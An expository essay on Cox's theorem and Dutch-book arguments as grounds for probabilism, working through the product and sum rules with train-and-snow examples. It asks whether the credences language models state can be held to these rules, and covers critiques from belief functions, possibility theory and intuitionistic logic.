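# Cox's theorem and Dutch-book arguments as justifications for coherent credences in AI systems

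## The product rule and the numbers in a trained model that it might govern

Cox's theorem and the Dutch-book arguments are two attempts to justify probabilism, the view that degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability. Cox's theorem, which the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, starts from requirements of consistency with ordinary logic. Dutch-book arguments, which go back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, start from bets. Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules will regard each of several bets as fair, even though together they lose money whatever happens. A language model produces a degree of belief, or something that looks like one, whenever a user asks it how likely an event is, and researchers have begun to check whether these numbers follow the same rules.

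A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the three usual rules for credences. Every credence lies between 0 and 1. A logical truth has credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences. This last rule is called the sum rule, or additivity. Together with the rule for logical truths, it implies that P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Someone with credence 0.7 that the train will be late and 0.4 that it will not be late violates this equation, because the two credences add up to 1.1.

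A conditional credence is a credence in A on the supposition that B is true, written P(A|B). The product rule ties it to the other numbers:

P(A and B) = P(A|B) × P(B)

Let A be "the train is late" and B be "it snows tomorrow", and suppose that a system states P(B) = 0.5, P(A|B) = 0.6 and P(A and B) = 0.4. These credences are inconsistent, because the product rule requires P(A and B) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The rule doesn't determine which number is wrong, since changing any one of them can restore consistency: P(A and B) to 0.3, P(A|B) to 0.8, or P(B) to two thirds.

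A set of credences is coherent when a single probability distribution could produce all of them. The economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use the word this way in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They distinguish coherence from accuracy with the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150 percent, and who is coherent but terrible at forecasting. The definition is straightforward for plain propositions, but for conditional credences it includes an unstated step. A probability distribution assigns numbers to snow and to snow with a late train, and the only way to get the conditional number from it is to divide the second by the first. Calling the three snow numbers "incoherent" therefore assumes the product rule without giving a reason to obey it.

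### A ratio, or a notion of its own

Many textbooks define conditional probability as P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), which is the product rule rearranged. The rule is then true by definition and needs no argument, so the system in the example cannot violate it. Its conditional credence is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the 0.6 it gives when asked must be something other than its conditional credence.

That is hard to accept, and Hájek's *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003) gives the best-known case against it. Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms identify conditional probability with the ratio. Hájek objects that this is an analysis of a notion people already had, so it could be wrong. Anyone could stipulate the meaning of "the probability of A given B" if it were a purely technical phrase, but philosophers who stipulate it go on to rely on its ordinary sense in their accounts of learning, confirmation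 and "if" sentences.

Hájek then lists cases where the ratio gives no number even though the conditional probability seems clear. The credence in B may be infinitesimal, or it may be zero, as it usually is for the proposition that tomorrow's temperature will take one exact value on a continuous scale. It may also be vague. A commuter might put snow anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6 and still be definite that, given snow, the train has a 0.6 chance of being late. Or there may be no credence in B, perhaps because the question has never come up. Hájek proves that every probability assignment over an uncountable set of possibilities has uncountably many such cases.

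The missing credence is the case that matters most for a language model. A user can ask a model how likely the train is to be late if it snows, and get 0.6, without anyone asking how likely snow is. The model has then stated a conditional credence but neither of the two credences in the ratio that defines it. The model may already encode those two, but that is an empirical claim, which the definition cannot establish.

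Hájek proposes taking conditional probability as basic and explaining unconditional probability in terms of it. P(A|B) must still equal the ratio P(A and B)/P(B) whenever both of those probabilities are sharp and P(B) is above zero. The snow numbers meet those conditions, so on this view the system has made a mistake. But the product rule is a substantive claim that needs an argument only if, as here, conditional probability has a meaning independent of the ratio.

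The literature has not settled on whether to start with unconditional or conditional probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, most authors, including de Finetti, start with unconditional ones, while Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi showed how to start with conditional ones. De Finetti's place in the first group is debatable. According to Baratgin's *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, de Finetti gave "A if B" its own status, true or false when B is true and void when B is false, and meant this as the first step towards conditional probability. In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, Van Horn (2017) contrasts a Cox-style approach with Rudolf Carnap's. Carnap assigned weights to complete descriptions of the world and defined the support that evidence e gives to a hypothesis h as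 the weight of e and h together divided by the weight of e. Cox started with the credibility of one proposition given another and tried to derive the rules, including the product rule.

### Four numbers that could be the conditional credence

It is fairly clear what a conditional credence means for a person, even if it is hard to measure. It is less clear for a language model, which is a network that takes text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. At least four different numbers in or around the model could be called P(A|B), and they are not guaranteed to agree.

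The most literal candidate for P(A|B) is the answer a model gives under a supposition. Someone asks "If it snows tomorrow, how likely is it that the train will be late?" and the model writes "0.6". This number can serve as P(A|B) in the product rule if the model takes the question as intended. But the question can also be read as asking for the probability that an "if" sentence is true. Logic textbooks often treat "if it snows, the train is late" as equivalent to "either it does not snow or the train is late". A system with 0.5 for snow and 0.4 for snow with a late train leaves 0.1 for snow with a punctual one, so it should give that sentence 0.9, whereas the product rule requires 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the conditional probability. Easwaran's survey *Conditional Probabilities* warns against explaining conditional probability as the probability of a conditional, because equating the two, together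 with plausible logical principles, leads to absurd results about ordinary probabilities.

Easwaran also distinguishes conditioning on a fact from intervening to bring it about. If the passengers on a platform are all checking their watches, the train is probably late, but making them check their watches would not delay it. The question "If they check their watches, how likely is it that the train is late?" is normally about conditioning, but a small change of wording can make it about intervening.

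Another factor is the elicitation, the way a credence is drawn from the model, which includes the question, its wording, and whatever else is in the prompt. In their baseline experiment, Andrews and Sarkar put every question to the model in a separate session, with no access to the other questions or answers, because deployed models receive questions from different users in that way. They also left token sampling random where the provider allowed it, and for their main model they repeated each question five times. "The system states P(B) = 0.5" is thus shorthand for one draw, or an average of draws, under one wording. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to anything that deserves to be called belief.

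*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), another test of this kind, includes a check of whether a model gives the same number to the same event under different descriptions. This check has to come before any arithmetic. If the model gives different numbers for "snow" and "frozen precipitation", it has no single credence in snow, only one for each description, and the product rule has nothing definite to apply to.

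A second candidate is the answer after an assertion. The prompt states "It is going to snow tomorrow" and asks how likely the train is to be late. Cox's framework gives some reason to treat this the same way as a supposition. In the tutorial *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, Van Horn (2003) writes X for a state of information, which is everything taken as known when someone assigns a plausibility, and "B, X" for the state after adding the information that B is true. Supposing B and being told B both seem to lead to that state.

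In practice, a model's answer to a question that begins "if it snows" can differ from its answer after a prompt that asserts snow. The assertion is evidence that somebody wrote that it will snow, and the writer could be mistaken, joking, or setting up a story. Van Horn draws a similar distinction for vague statements, where "I was told that Jim is tall" can serve as a proposition in place of "Jim is tall". Answers of 0.6 to the "if" question and 0.55 after the bare assertion may just reflect the possibility that the source is unreliable.

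*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) uses a different check for forecasts made after an assertion. It compares the forecast made before an update with the average of the forecasts made after each possible update, weighted by how likely each update was beforehand. Suppose the system gives a late train 0.6 when told that it will snow and 0.3 when told that it will not. If its credence in snow was 0.5, its earlier credence in a late train should have been 0.45. This check doesn't use the answer to an "if" question or the credence in "snow and a late train", so a system could pass it without any change to the three snow numbers.

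The token probability is a third kind of number. After the text "It snowed all night and the train was", the network assigns some probability to "late" as the next token. This is a valid conditional probability, but it is conditional on a text beginning with those words, and it reflects actual snow only so far as texts about snow do. It may be low because "delayed" is the more common word, which has no bearing on whether the train was late. The model also produces its stated probabilities by sampling tokens. When it writes "0.6" as its probability that the train was late, the tokens that make up "0.6" perhaps had probability 0.3, which is the probability of writing that number and not a credence about the train.

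The last number is the answer the model gives after further training. Developers could train the model on documents reporting that it snowed, which changes its weights, and then ask about the train without mentioning snow in the prompt. This resembles what philosophers mean by learning. Under conditionalization, the traditional rule for learning, the new credence in A after gaining evidence E with certainty should equal the old credence in A conditional on E, or p_new(A) = p_old(A|E) in Easwaran's notation. This equation links numbers from two different times, whereas the product rule concerns three numbers held at once. A model could therefore obey the product rule before training on the snow reports and still give any number for the train afterward.

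### What the founders set out to show

Ramsey remarked in passing, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", that someone whose credences violate the laws of probability could have a book made against them. Commentators have disputed ever since what he meant to prove by this. De Finetti, who reached the idea independently, set credences equal to betting quotients. A betting quotient is the price per unit of stake at which a person will take either side of a bet. In a Paris lecture published in 1937, de Finetti handled conditional credences with a bet that the parties call off if the condition fails. Both men regarded a violation of the rules as a kind of inconsistency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so the lost money was not their main concern.

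Cox was arguing against the view, held by many statisticians, that probabilities are long-run frequencies of repeatable events. That view does not explain why rules for counting frequencies should apply to the credibility of a single proposition. In *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (1946), Cox set out to derive the rules from requirements on plausible reasoning in general, without using frequencies. The physicist E. T. Jaynes later built a view of science on the result. In a passage that Van Horn quotes, he called the rules of probability "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference" of any kind. Jaynes's draft chapter *The Quantitative Rules* (1994) lists three starting points: real numbers for degrees of plausibility, qualitative agreement with common sense, and consistency.

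Cox's argument assumes little about multiplication, which is easiest to see in his later book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961). Besides the rules of logic, the book uses two axioms. The first is that the probability of a proposition on given evidence determines the probability of its denial. The second is that the probability of two propositions together depends only on the probability of one of them and the probability of the other once the first is assumed true. In the train example, 0.5 and 0.6 must together determine the probability of "snow and a late train", but the axiom itself doesn't require that probability to be 0.30.

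## Cox's derivation of probability from classical logic

Getting from Cox's axiom about "and" to multiplication takes only a few more assumptions, most of them from ordinary logic. Van Horn states them as five requirements and gives a proof, borrowing from Jaynes and the logician Jeff Paris.

Jaynes's textbook *Probability Theory* (2003) presents the requirements as a specification for a robot that has to reason from incomplete information. His example of such reasoning is a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. This doesn't prove that the man is a thief, since he could own the shop and be on his way home from a masquerade party, but the policeman has no real doubt. Jaynes wanted explicit rules by which a machine could reach such conclusions.

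Jaynes called his three conditions (real numbers, common sense and consistency) "desiderata" because they state goals and don't assert that anything is true. Consistency means, first of all, that if the robot can reach a conclusion by more than one route, every route must give the same result. Most of the mathematics in Cox's theorem comes from this requirement. Jaynes claimed that a rational person who noticed a violation of one of the desiderata in their own thinking would want to correct it, but he did not claim that human minds contain the real numbers the first condition calls for.

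### The five requirements

Van Horn writes (A|X) for the plausibility of A in the state of information X, and requires it to be a single real number. Known truths get the highest value, T. A higher number means that a proposition is more credible, but at this stage only the order of the numbers has meaning, so a proposition with plausibility 0.8 isn't "twice" as plausible as one with 0.4. Jaynes thought that this requirement was practically unavoidable for a machine, which must store each plausibility as some physical quantity such as a voltage. Van Horn defends it more modestly, on the grounds that people measure time, distance and temperature with single numbers, and that a single number is the simplest option.

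Agreement with propositional logic has four parts. Equivalent propositions have equal plausibility. Tautologies, such as "it will snow or it won't", have plausibility T. Learning B and then C puts the reasoner in the same position as learning "B and C". If "not A" isn't certain, the reasoner can add A to a consistent state of information without contradiction.

The third requirement is that the plausibility of "not A" is a function S of the plausibility of A, and that S never rises when its input rises. Someone who becomes more confident that the train will be late should not also become more confident that it will be on time. Cox thought that every school of probability could accept this, because any argument that strengthens a conclusion weakens its denial. The requirement also fits the use of a single number, since fully describing someone's uncertainty about A would take two numbers if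 the plausibilities of A and "not A" could vary independently.

The next requirement is density. Between any two numbers on the plausibility scale there must be an allowed value. For any three allowed values, there must also be a state of information and three propositions such that the first proposition has the first value, the second has the second value given the first proposition, and the third has the third value given the other two. The allowed values could be just the fractions, since there is a fraction between any two numbers. Van Horn defends the requirement on the grounds that Cox wanted a general logic. Propositional logic applies to any subject matter, so its extension should at least be able to handle three unrelated propositions, however plausible each one is.

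The last requirement concerns "and". There must be a continuous function F, strictly increasing in both inputs (except where an input stands for impossibility), such that

(A and B|X) = F[(A|B,X), (B|X)]

Cox used examples to argue for this dependence. The Victorian logician John Venn had doubted that testimony, memory and long calculations could all obey one set of laws. Cox answered that they all involve conjunctions. Sir John Maundeville asserted in his *Travels* that Noah's Ark could still be seen on Mount Ararat on a clear day. For this to be probable on his word, it must be probable that he wrote from recollection rather than fancy, probable given this that his memory was sound, and probable given both that he or his informants had really seen the Ark. Likewise, the final balance on a long bank statement is right only if every addition along the way is right.

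Cox treats the conditional plausibility (A|B,X) as a basic numerical input to F rather than defining it as a ratio, so the product rule has to be derived.

Continuity means that a tiny change in the plausibility of snow can't make the plausibility of "snow and a late train" jump. Strict increase means that if snow becomes more plausible, and a late train given snow becomes no less plausible, then the conjunction becomes more plausible. Some people would accept only that the conjunction must not become less plausible, but the theorem needs the stronger condition. The rule "take the smaller of the two inputs" satisfies the weaker one, and Van Horn notes that it is compatible with all the other requirements, although it isn't probability on any scale. Cox did not list strict increase as an assumption in his 1946 article. He assumed that F was twice differentiable, and Van Horn found that the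 proof also relies on strict increase.

### Why those two inputs

The choice of (A|B,X) and (B|X) as the inputs of F needs a defence, because it already fixes which two plausibilities the product rule combines. Van Horn considers four numbers on which the plausibility of "A and B" might depend: (A|X), (B|X), (A|B,X) and (B|A,X). There are fifteen ways to pick one or more of them, but only nine are distinct, because "A and B" is the same proposition as "B and A" and swapping A and B turns some choices into others.

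Four of the nine fail in extreme cases. Suppose the plausibility of "A and B" depended only on (A|X), and let A be a tautology. Then "A and B" is equivalent to B, so the function's output would have to be the plausibility of B, but its input is T whatever B is. The same case rules out the pair (A|X) and (A|B,X), since both inputs are T. To rule out (A|B,X) alone, or the pair (A|B,X) and (B|A,X), let A and B be the same proposition. Every input is then T, because a proposition is certain given itself, but the correct output is the plausibility of A, which could be anything.

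The plausibility of "A and B" can't be a function of the separate plausibilities (A|X) and (B|X) alone. Take a coin for which heads is exactly as plausible as tails, and let A be "heads". If B is also "heads", then "A and B" is as plausible as heads. If B is "tails", then "A and B" is impossible. The function would have the same two inputs in both cases, so it couldn't give both answers. Keeping such a function would mean forbidding a proposition from being exactly as plausible as its denial. Jaynes gives an example using eye and hair color. It may be quite plausible that the next person you meet has a blue left eye, and quite plausible that the person has a brown right eye, but it is extremely implausible that both are true. Blue eyes and black hair may be just as plausible separately, but they go together reasonably often.

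That leaves four candidates: Cox's pair, Cox's pair with (A|X) added, Cox's pair with (B|A,X) added, and all four numbers together. Researchers disagree about what to do with them. In 1969 Myron Tribus claimed to have eliminated all but Cox's pair, and Jaynes reports this as an established result. Podobnik and Živko (2005), in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, also hold that only Cox's pair avoids evident inconsistencies.

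Tribus rejected the two candidates that include (B|A,X) because they sometimes call for a plausibility in an inconsistent state of information, but Van Horn replies that one can pick an arbitrary value for such cases. Tribus left the elimination of the candidate that adds (A|X) as an exercise for the student. Van Horn concludes that "there is no completely compelling reason" to prefer any one of the four. He chooses Cox's pair because it is the simplest, many people find it intuitive, and he knew of no controversy about it.

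Van Horn seems to be right about this. A function of three or four numbers can ignore the extra ones, so a counterexample to all such functions would also be a counterexample to Cox's pair. Ruling out the larger sets would require showing that the extra inputs never make a difference, which is harder than finding a contradiction in one extreme case. Jaynes does give a good informal argument for Cox's pair. To judge whether "A and B" is true, the robot can first judge B. If B is false, the conjunction is false whatever A is. If B is true, the robot only has to judge A given B. A robot that has (B|X) and (A|B,X) would therefore learn nothing more about the conjunction from (A|X).

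### Grouping three propositions in two ways

The next step uses the fact that "A and B and C" needs no brackets. Let C be "it snows", let B be "the train is late", and let A be "a commuter misses a meeting". Write

x = (A|B,C,X), y = (B|C,X), z = (C|X)

so that z is the plausibility of snow, y that of a late train given snow, and x that of a missed meeting given both.

One way to reach the plausibility of all three is to treat "B and C" as a single proposition. Its plausibility is F(y,z), and bringing in A gives F(x,F(y,z)). The other way is to treat "A and B" as a single proposition. Its plausibility given snow is F(x,y), and bringing in C gives F(F(x,y),z). The two groupings are logically equivalent, and equivalent propositions have equal plausibility. Therefore

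F(x,F(y,z)) = F(F(x,y),z)

Mathematicians call this the associativity equation, and Jaynes traces its history back to work by Niels Henrik Abel in 1826.

Suppose x = 0.8, y = 0.6 and z = 0.5. If F is multiplication, snow and a late train together get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and adding the missed meeting gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Grouped the other way, the late train and the missed meeting get 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 given snow, and adding snow gives 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24 again. If F is the average of its inputs, the two groupings give 0.675 and 0.6, so F cannot be the average.

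Averaging is a poor rule for "and" in any case, but the equation also excludes rules that look reasonable. Consider

F(x,y) = xy[1 + (1 − x)(1 − y)]

This rule is continuous and strictly increasing, and if one proposition is certain, the conjunction is exactly as plausible as the other. But the rule can give a conjunction of three propositions two different plausibilities, a problem that doesn't appear with only two propositions. With the three numbers above, grouping the snow with the late train first gives 0.3249, while grouping the late train with the missed meeting first gives 0.3216.

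Like multiplication, the rule F(x,y) = xy/(x + y − xy) gives the same result however three propositions are grouped. It gives 0.375 for snow and a late train, and 0.343 for all three propositions.

The argument from grouping establishes the equation only for values of x, y and z that some three propositions have. The density requirement ensures that such propositions exist for values throughout the scale, and the continuity of F extends the equation to every value in between. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern gives a counterexample with finitely many possibilities to a version of the theorem without the density requirement.

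### From associativity to the product rule

Since xy/(x + y − xy) satisfies the associativity equation, the equation can't force F to multiply the plausibilities as they stand. It does force F to be multiplication after a rescaling. A theorem of the mathematician János Aczél covers every F that is continuous, strictly increasing and associative. For any such F there is a continuous, strictly increasing function g with

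g(F(x,y)) = g(x) + g(y)

Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product. If w(x) stands for e raised to the power g(x), then w(F(x,y)) = w(x) × w(y).

The reason is similar to why people can measure length by laying rods end to end. Any plausibility below certainty can serve as the unit. Combining two copies of it under F gives a lower plausibility, combining three gives a lower one still, and the grouping doesn't matter because F is associative. Because F is continuous, there is also a half unit, which yields the unit when combined with itself, and there are other fractions of the unit too. Every plausibility above the lowest then has a definite distance from certainty, and F adds these distances. The function g is the negative of the distance. For the rule xy/(x + y − xy), the distance of a plausibility x from certainty is 1/x − 1. The distances of 0.6 and 0.5 are 2/3 and 1, and their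 sum, 5/3, is the distance of 0.375, which is the plausibility the rule gives for 0.6 and 0.5.

Applied to the requirement on "and", Aczél's theorem gives

w(A and B|X) = w(A|B,X) × w(B|X)

This is the product rule for plausibilities rescaled by w. The rescaling preserves the order of credibility because w is strictly increasing. The only quantities the proof has added so far are distances from certainty, in Aczél's theorem. It has not added the credences of alternative possibilities or used any property of negation.

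Cox reached the same result by calculus, on the assumption that F is differentiable. Write F₁ and F₂ for the derivatives of F with respect to its first and second inputs, and G for the ratio F₂/F₁. Differentiating the associativity equation shows that the product G(x,y) × G(y,z) doesn't depend on y. This is possible only if G(x,y) = c × H(x)/H(y), for some constant c and some function H of one variable. Integration then gives

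w(F(y,z)) = w(y) × w(z)^c

where the logarithm of w is the integral of 1/H. If one puts this back into the associativity equation, everything cancels except w(z) to the power c² on one side and w(z) to the power c on the other. So c = 1, since c can't be zero when F increases in both inputs. Aczél's proof needs no derivatives, but Jaynes points out that it fills eleven pages. Dupré and Tipler (2006), in *The Cox Theorem*, assume neither continuity nor differentiability and instead extend plausibility to unknown quantities.

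The product rule determines the ends of the scale. "B and a tautology" is equivalent to B, so w(B|X) = w(T) × w(B|X), and therefore w(T) = 1. Known falsehoods must have w = 0. If their value were 0.09, then by the density requirement there would be a proposition with a rescaled plausibility of about 0.2, and a second one with the same value given the first. Their conjunction would have a value of about 0.04, lower than that of a known falsehood. Any other positive value for falsehoods leads to the same contradiction.

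### The sum rule

The derivation now introduces negation through a function S that maps the rescaled plausibility of A to that of not A, so that w(not A|X) = S(w(A|X)). Denying a proposition twice restores it, so S(S(x)) = x. Many functions satisfy this condition. A stronger one comes from calculating the same plausibility in two ways, as with the associativity equation.

The proposition this time is "it snows and the train is on time". Let y be the rescaled plausibility that it snows, and x the rescaled plausibility that it snows and the train is late. By the product rule, the plausibility that the train is late given snow is x/y, so the plausibility that it is on time given snow is S(x/y). Multiplying this by y gives the plausibility of the whole proposition, y × S(x/y).

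The other route starts from the denial of "snow and a late train", which has the value S(x). If that denial is true, either there is no snow or there is snow with a punctual train. "No snow" has the value S(y) and implies the denial, so by the product rule its value given the denial is S(y)/S(x). Snow with a punctual train is the only alternative, so it has S(S(y)/S(x)) given the denial. Multiplying by the value for the denial gives the second expression, and the two must agree:

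y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x))

Let y = 0.5 and x = 0.3. With S(t) = 1 − t, the direct route gives 0.5 × S(0.3/0.5) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. By the other route, the denial has 0.7, and "no snow" given the denial has 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. "Snow" given the denial therefore has about 0.286, and 0.7 × 0.286 is also 0.2. The function S(t) = (1 − t)/(1 + t) also returns the original value when applied twice. For example, it takes 0.6 to 0.25 and 0.25 back to 0.6. But it gives 0.125 by the direct route and about 0.127 by the other, so it fails the requirement that the two routes agree.

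Cox showed that the functions that pass are those for which

w(A|X)^m + w(not A|X)^m = 1

for some positive exponent m. The product rule can't determine m, because it holds for every power of w if it holds for w. In terms of the rods, m corresponds to the choice of a unit of length, which the rule for "and" leaves free. Cox took the exponent to be 1 as a matter of convenience. Van Horn fixes it by means of a midpoint. Exactly one plausibility equals the plausibility of its own denial, as with heads on a fair coin, and there is exactly one power of w that gives this plausibility the value 1/2. Call the resulting scale p. On that scale the only solution is S(x) = 1 − x, and so

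p(A|X) + p(not A|X) = 1

The product rule holds for p as well, since p is a power of w.

Additivity for incompatible propositions follows from the two rules together. "A or B" is the denial of "not A and not B". Leaving out X, its probability is therefore

1 − p(not A) × p(not B|not A) = 1 − p(not A) × [1 − p(B|not A)] = p(A) + p(not A and B)

Since p(not A and B) equals p(B) − p(A and B), the result is

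p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B)

If snow has probability 0.5, a late train 0.45, and both together 0.3, then "snow or a late train" has probability 0.5 + 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.65. When two statements can't both be true, the probability of both is zero, so their separate probabilities add. The order of proof mattered to Jaynes because textbooks usually begin with additivity as an axiom, which he thought looked arbitrary, whereas Cox derives it from consistency.

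The product and sum rules are sufficient because "and" and "not" are enough to build every compound proposition. For example, four propositions can be true or false in sixteen combinations. Once the robot has probabilities for those sixteen, the two rules determine a probability for each of the 65,536 logically distinct propositions that can be built from the original four.

### Probability after a rescaling

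Van Horn's final theorem is that some continuous, strictly increasing function p turns the original plausibilities into numbers that obey the rules of probability. The original plausibilities need not obey those rules themselves. A system that gives snow 0.5, a late train given snow 0.6, and both together 0.375 violates the product rule, but it might still meet all five requirements, with F(x, y) = xy/(x + y − xy). If no such function p exists for a system, the system must violate at least one of the five. The requirements are consistent, since ordinary probability theory satisfies them all.

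Neither Cox nor his followers regarded the rescaling as a weakness. Cox compared it to measuring the pitch of a stairway, which a builder can give as an angle or as the ratio of a step's height to its width. He wanted principles of inference that hold however one measures probability, as Carnot's principle in thermodynamics holds on every scale of temperature. Podobnik and Živko compare it to physics, where different potentials can describe the same field and physicists pick whichever is convenient. If one replaced every probability by its logarithm, certainty would be zero, the product rule would become an addition, and the sum rule would become an awkward equation between exponentials. On this view, people use probabilities because the two rules are simplest on that scale, not because the scale is more correct than others.

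Jaynes also argued that the probabilities are more definite than the plausibilities from which the proof began. He relied on another of his desiderata, that the robot must represent equivalent states of knowledge by equivalent plausibilities. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of n propositions is true and has no information favoring any of them, as with the six faces of a die about which it knows nothing else. Swapping the labels of two faces leaves its state of knowledge unchanged, so all six must be equally plausible. Equal plausibilities have equal values of p, and the values of p for exclusive and exhaustive alternatives add up to 1, so each face has p = 1/6. This value is the same whatever scale the robot began with, while the original plausibility could be any increasing function of p.

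At this point in the book, Jaynes had worked this out only for symmetrical cases, though he expected it to hold in general. He also accepted that the robot could store any strictly increasing function of p instead of p. He thought this would not change the robot's observable behaviour, but that assumes whoever reads its answers knows which scale it is using.

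## Disputes over Cox's requirements and attempts to repair them

Anyone who accepts Van Horn's proof but rejects its conclusion must reject at least one of the five requirements, and critics have objected to all of them. Some of the objections have good answers, while others leave the theorem valid but narrow the range of reasoners it applies to.

### One number or two

The requirement of a single number for each proposition most clearly separates probability from its rivals. The statistician Glenn Shafer developed the theory of belief functions, in which a person has a degree of belief in A and a degree of doubt, which is the degree of belief in "not A". The two need not add up to 1, so someone with no evidence about A can set both to 0.

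The computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade use a different pair of numbers in possibility theory. The possibility of A measures how far the evidence leaves A open, and the necessity of A measures how far the evidence establishes it. The necessity of A is 1 minus the possibility of "not A". Without evidence, A has possibility 1 and necessity 0. Jah (2026), in *The Geometry of Knowing*, treats the two numbers as limits, so every probability between them is compatible with the evidence.

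Both theories also violate the requirement on negation. If a person's belief that a train will be late is 0, their belief that it will be on time could be any number from 0 to 1, so no function S can determine the second number from the first. Van Horn therefore treats the two requirements as ones to accept or reject together.

The main argument for using two numbers concerns how to represent ignorance. Shafer asked whether there are living beings in orbit around the star Sirius, a question on which most people have no evidence. Someone who expresses ignorance by giving equal probabilities to "life" and "no life" gives life a probability of 1/2. But the same person could list three possibilities (life, planets without life, and no planets), and equal probabilities would then give life 1/3, even though the person has learned nothing new about Sirius. With belief functions, the person can give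 both "life" and "no life" a belief of 0 under either list.

Bayesians answer that the two lists express different information, a reply Van Horn thinks originated with Jaynes. Someone who knew of no connection between life and planets would have to add a fourth possibility, life without planets. Two of the four possibilities would then include life, so its probability would again be 1/2. Shafer's list has three entries because Shafer knows that life around a star needs a planet, and this knowledge is a reason to think life less probable.

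This removes the contradiction but doesn't show that 1/3 is a good description of what most people know about Sirius. A person might also give 1/3 to a fair die landing on 1 or 2, which rests on much better evidence. Bayesians say the two credences differ in how they respond to new information. For example, a person can give 1/2 to drawing a white ball from an urn known to be half white, and also from an urn whose mixture is unknown, but ten white balls in a row (each put back after the draw) should raise the number only for the second urn. This reasoning requires probabilities for the possible mixtures, which raises the problem of representing ignorance again. Jaynes proposed deriving such probabilities from changes to the problem that leave the state of information the same. Van Horn concedes that this method sometimes allows several answers and sometimes none, and that Bayesians have not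 agreed on a solution.

Jah's paper gives a recent example of what a second number can add. It compares two programs, one using probabilities and the other possibilities, that track a satellite over a simulated two days that include a manoeuvre and a measurement bias. Both ended with errors of about a metre. By then the probabilistic program was reporting extremely little uncertainty, and its output contained no lasting sign of a kilometre-scale disturbance along the way. The possibilistic program gave earlier warning and kept reporting a wide margin of ignorance. This is a fair criticism of the probabilistic program, which relied on the assumption that its model of the orbit was complete. A Bayesian could answer by adding uncertainty about the model, though this would make the program more complicated.

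A single number also makes any two propositions comparable. Life near Sirius must be more plausible than snow in Oslo next Tuesday, less plausible, or equally plausible, but some people would refuse to choose. Halpern calls comparability a strong assumption. Van Horn (2003) defends using a single number on practical grounds. It is simpler, and it lets people make decisions by maximising expected utility, for which theories with two numbers have no equally simple substitute. These are reasons to want the requirement, but they don't make someone who rejects it inconsistent.

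### The minimum rule

The requirement that F be strictly increasing excludes the rule "take the smaller of the two inputs". Dubois and Prade showed in 1990 that a system can use this rule for "and" and S(x) = 1 − x for "not" without being a rescaled form of probability.

Some systems that compute conjunctions by taking a minimum cannot be rescaled into probability. Suppose a system gives known truths 1, known falsehoods 0, and every undecided proposition 1/2, and values "A and B" at the smaller of A's value and B's value given A. If snow is undecided, and a late train would still be undecided if it snowed, then "snow and a late train" is also undecided, and the rule correctly gives 1/2. If snow would rule out a late train, the rule correctly gives 0, the smaller of 1/2 and 0. To turn this system into probability, a rescaling w would have to satisfy w(1/2) × w(1/2) = w(1/2). Only 0 and 1 equal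 their own squares, so an undecided proposition would end up with the value of a known falsehood or a known truth.

The argument from grouping three propositions doesn't exclude the minimum rule, because the smallest of three numbers is the same however one groups them. Requiring F to be strictly increasing does exclude it. If snow has plausibility 1/2, raising the plausibility of a late train given snow from 1/2 to 1 must raise the plausibility of the conjunction, but the minimum stays at 1/2. Cox's assumption that F is twice differentiable also excludes the rule, because the minimum has a kink where its inputs are equal.

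There is a good argument for strictness. "Snow and a late train" is false whenever "snow" is false, and also when it snows but the train is on time. Someone who is unsure the train will be late but still finds the two claims equally plausible is ignoring that extra way of being wrong. A defender of the three-valued system could reply that a scale of "no", "unknown" and "yes" is too coarse to represent the difference. This reply is consistent, and it means that strictness, like density, is partly a demand for a fine enough scale.

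### The law of the excluded middle

Cox's theorem extends classical logic, in which "A or not A" is always true. Intuitionists reject this law. They hold that mathematics consists of mental constructions, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic*, leaves the law without sufficient grounds. A teaching handout, *HO intuitionism*, illustrates this with the question of whether the digits of pi contain a run of 666 consecutive sixes. Until someone finds such a run or proves that there can't be one, an intuitionist won't assert that it either occurs or doesn't.

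In *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004), the philosopher Mark Colyvan concluded that the theorem can't show probability to be the only coherent way of representing uncertainty, because its logical assumptions include the law of excluded middle. According to Vukutu's blog post *Limits of Bayesianism*, Colyvan thought these assumptions were inappropriate for many domains with uncertainty, and perhaps for most.

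An intuitionist would reject some steps in Cox's derivation. The equation S(S(x)) = x assumes that denying a proposition twice restores it, but in intuitionistic logic "not not A" doesn't imply A. An intuitionist who has neither found a run of sixes nor proved that none exists might also want to give low plausibility both to the claim that there is one and to its negation. The two numbers would then add up to less than 1, as Shafer's belief and doubt can.

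In the 2017 paper, Van Horn accepts the limit and sets out to extend classical logic, without trying to cover intuitionistic logic. This seems right, and it makes little difference to most forecasts. "The train will be late", for example, is either true or false once someone has fixed how many minutes count as late. But accepting the limit means giving up Jaynes's claim that the rules of probability are the unique consistent rules for inference of any kind.

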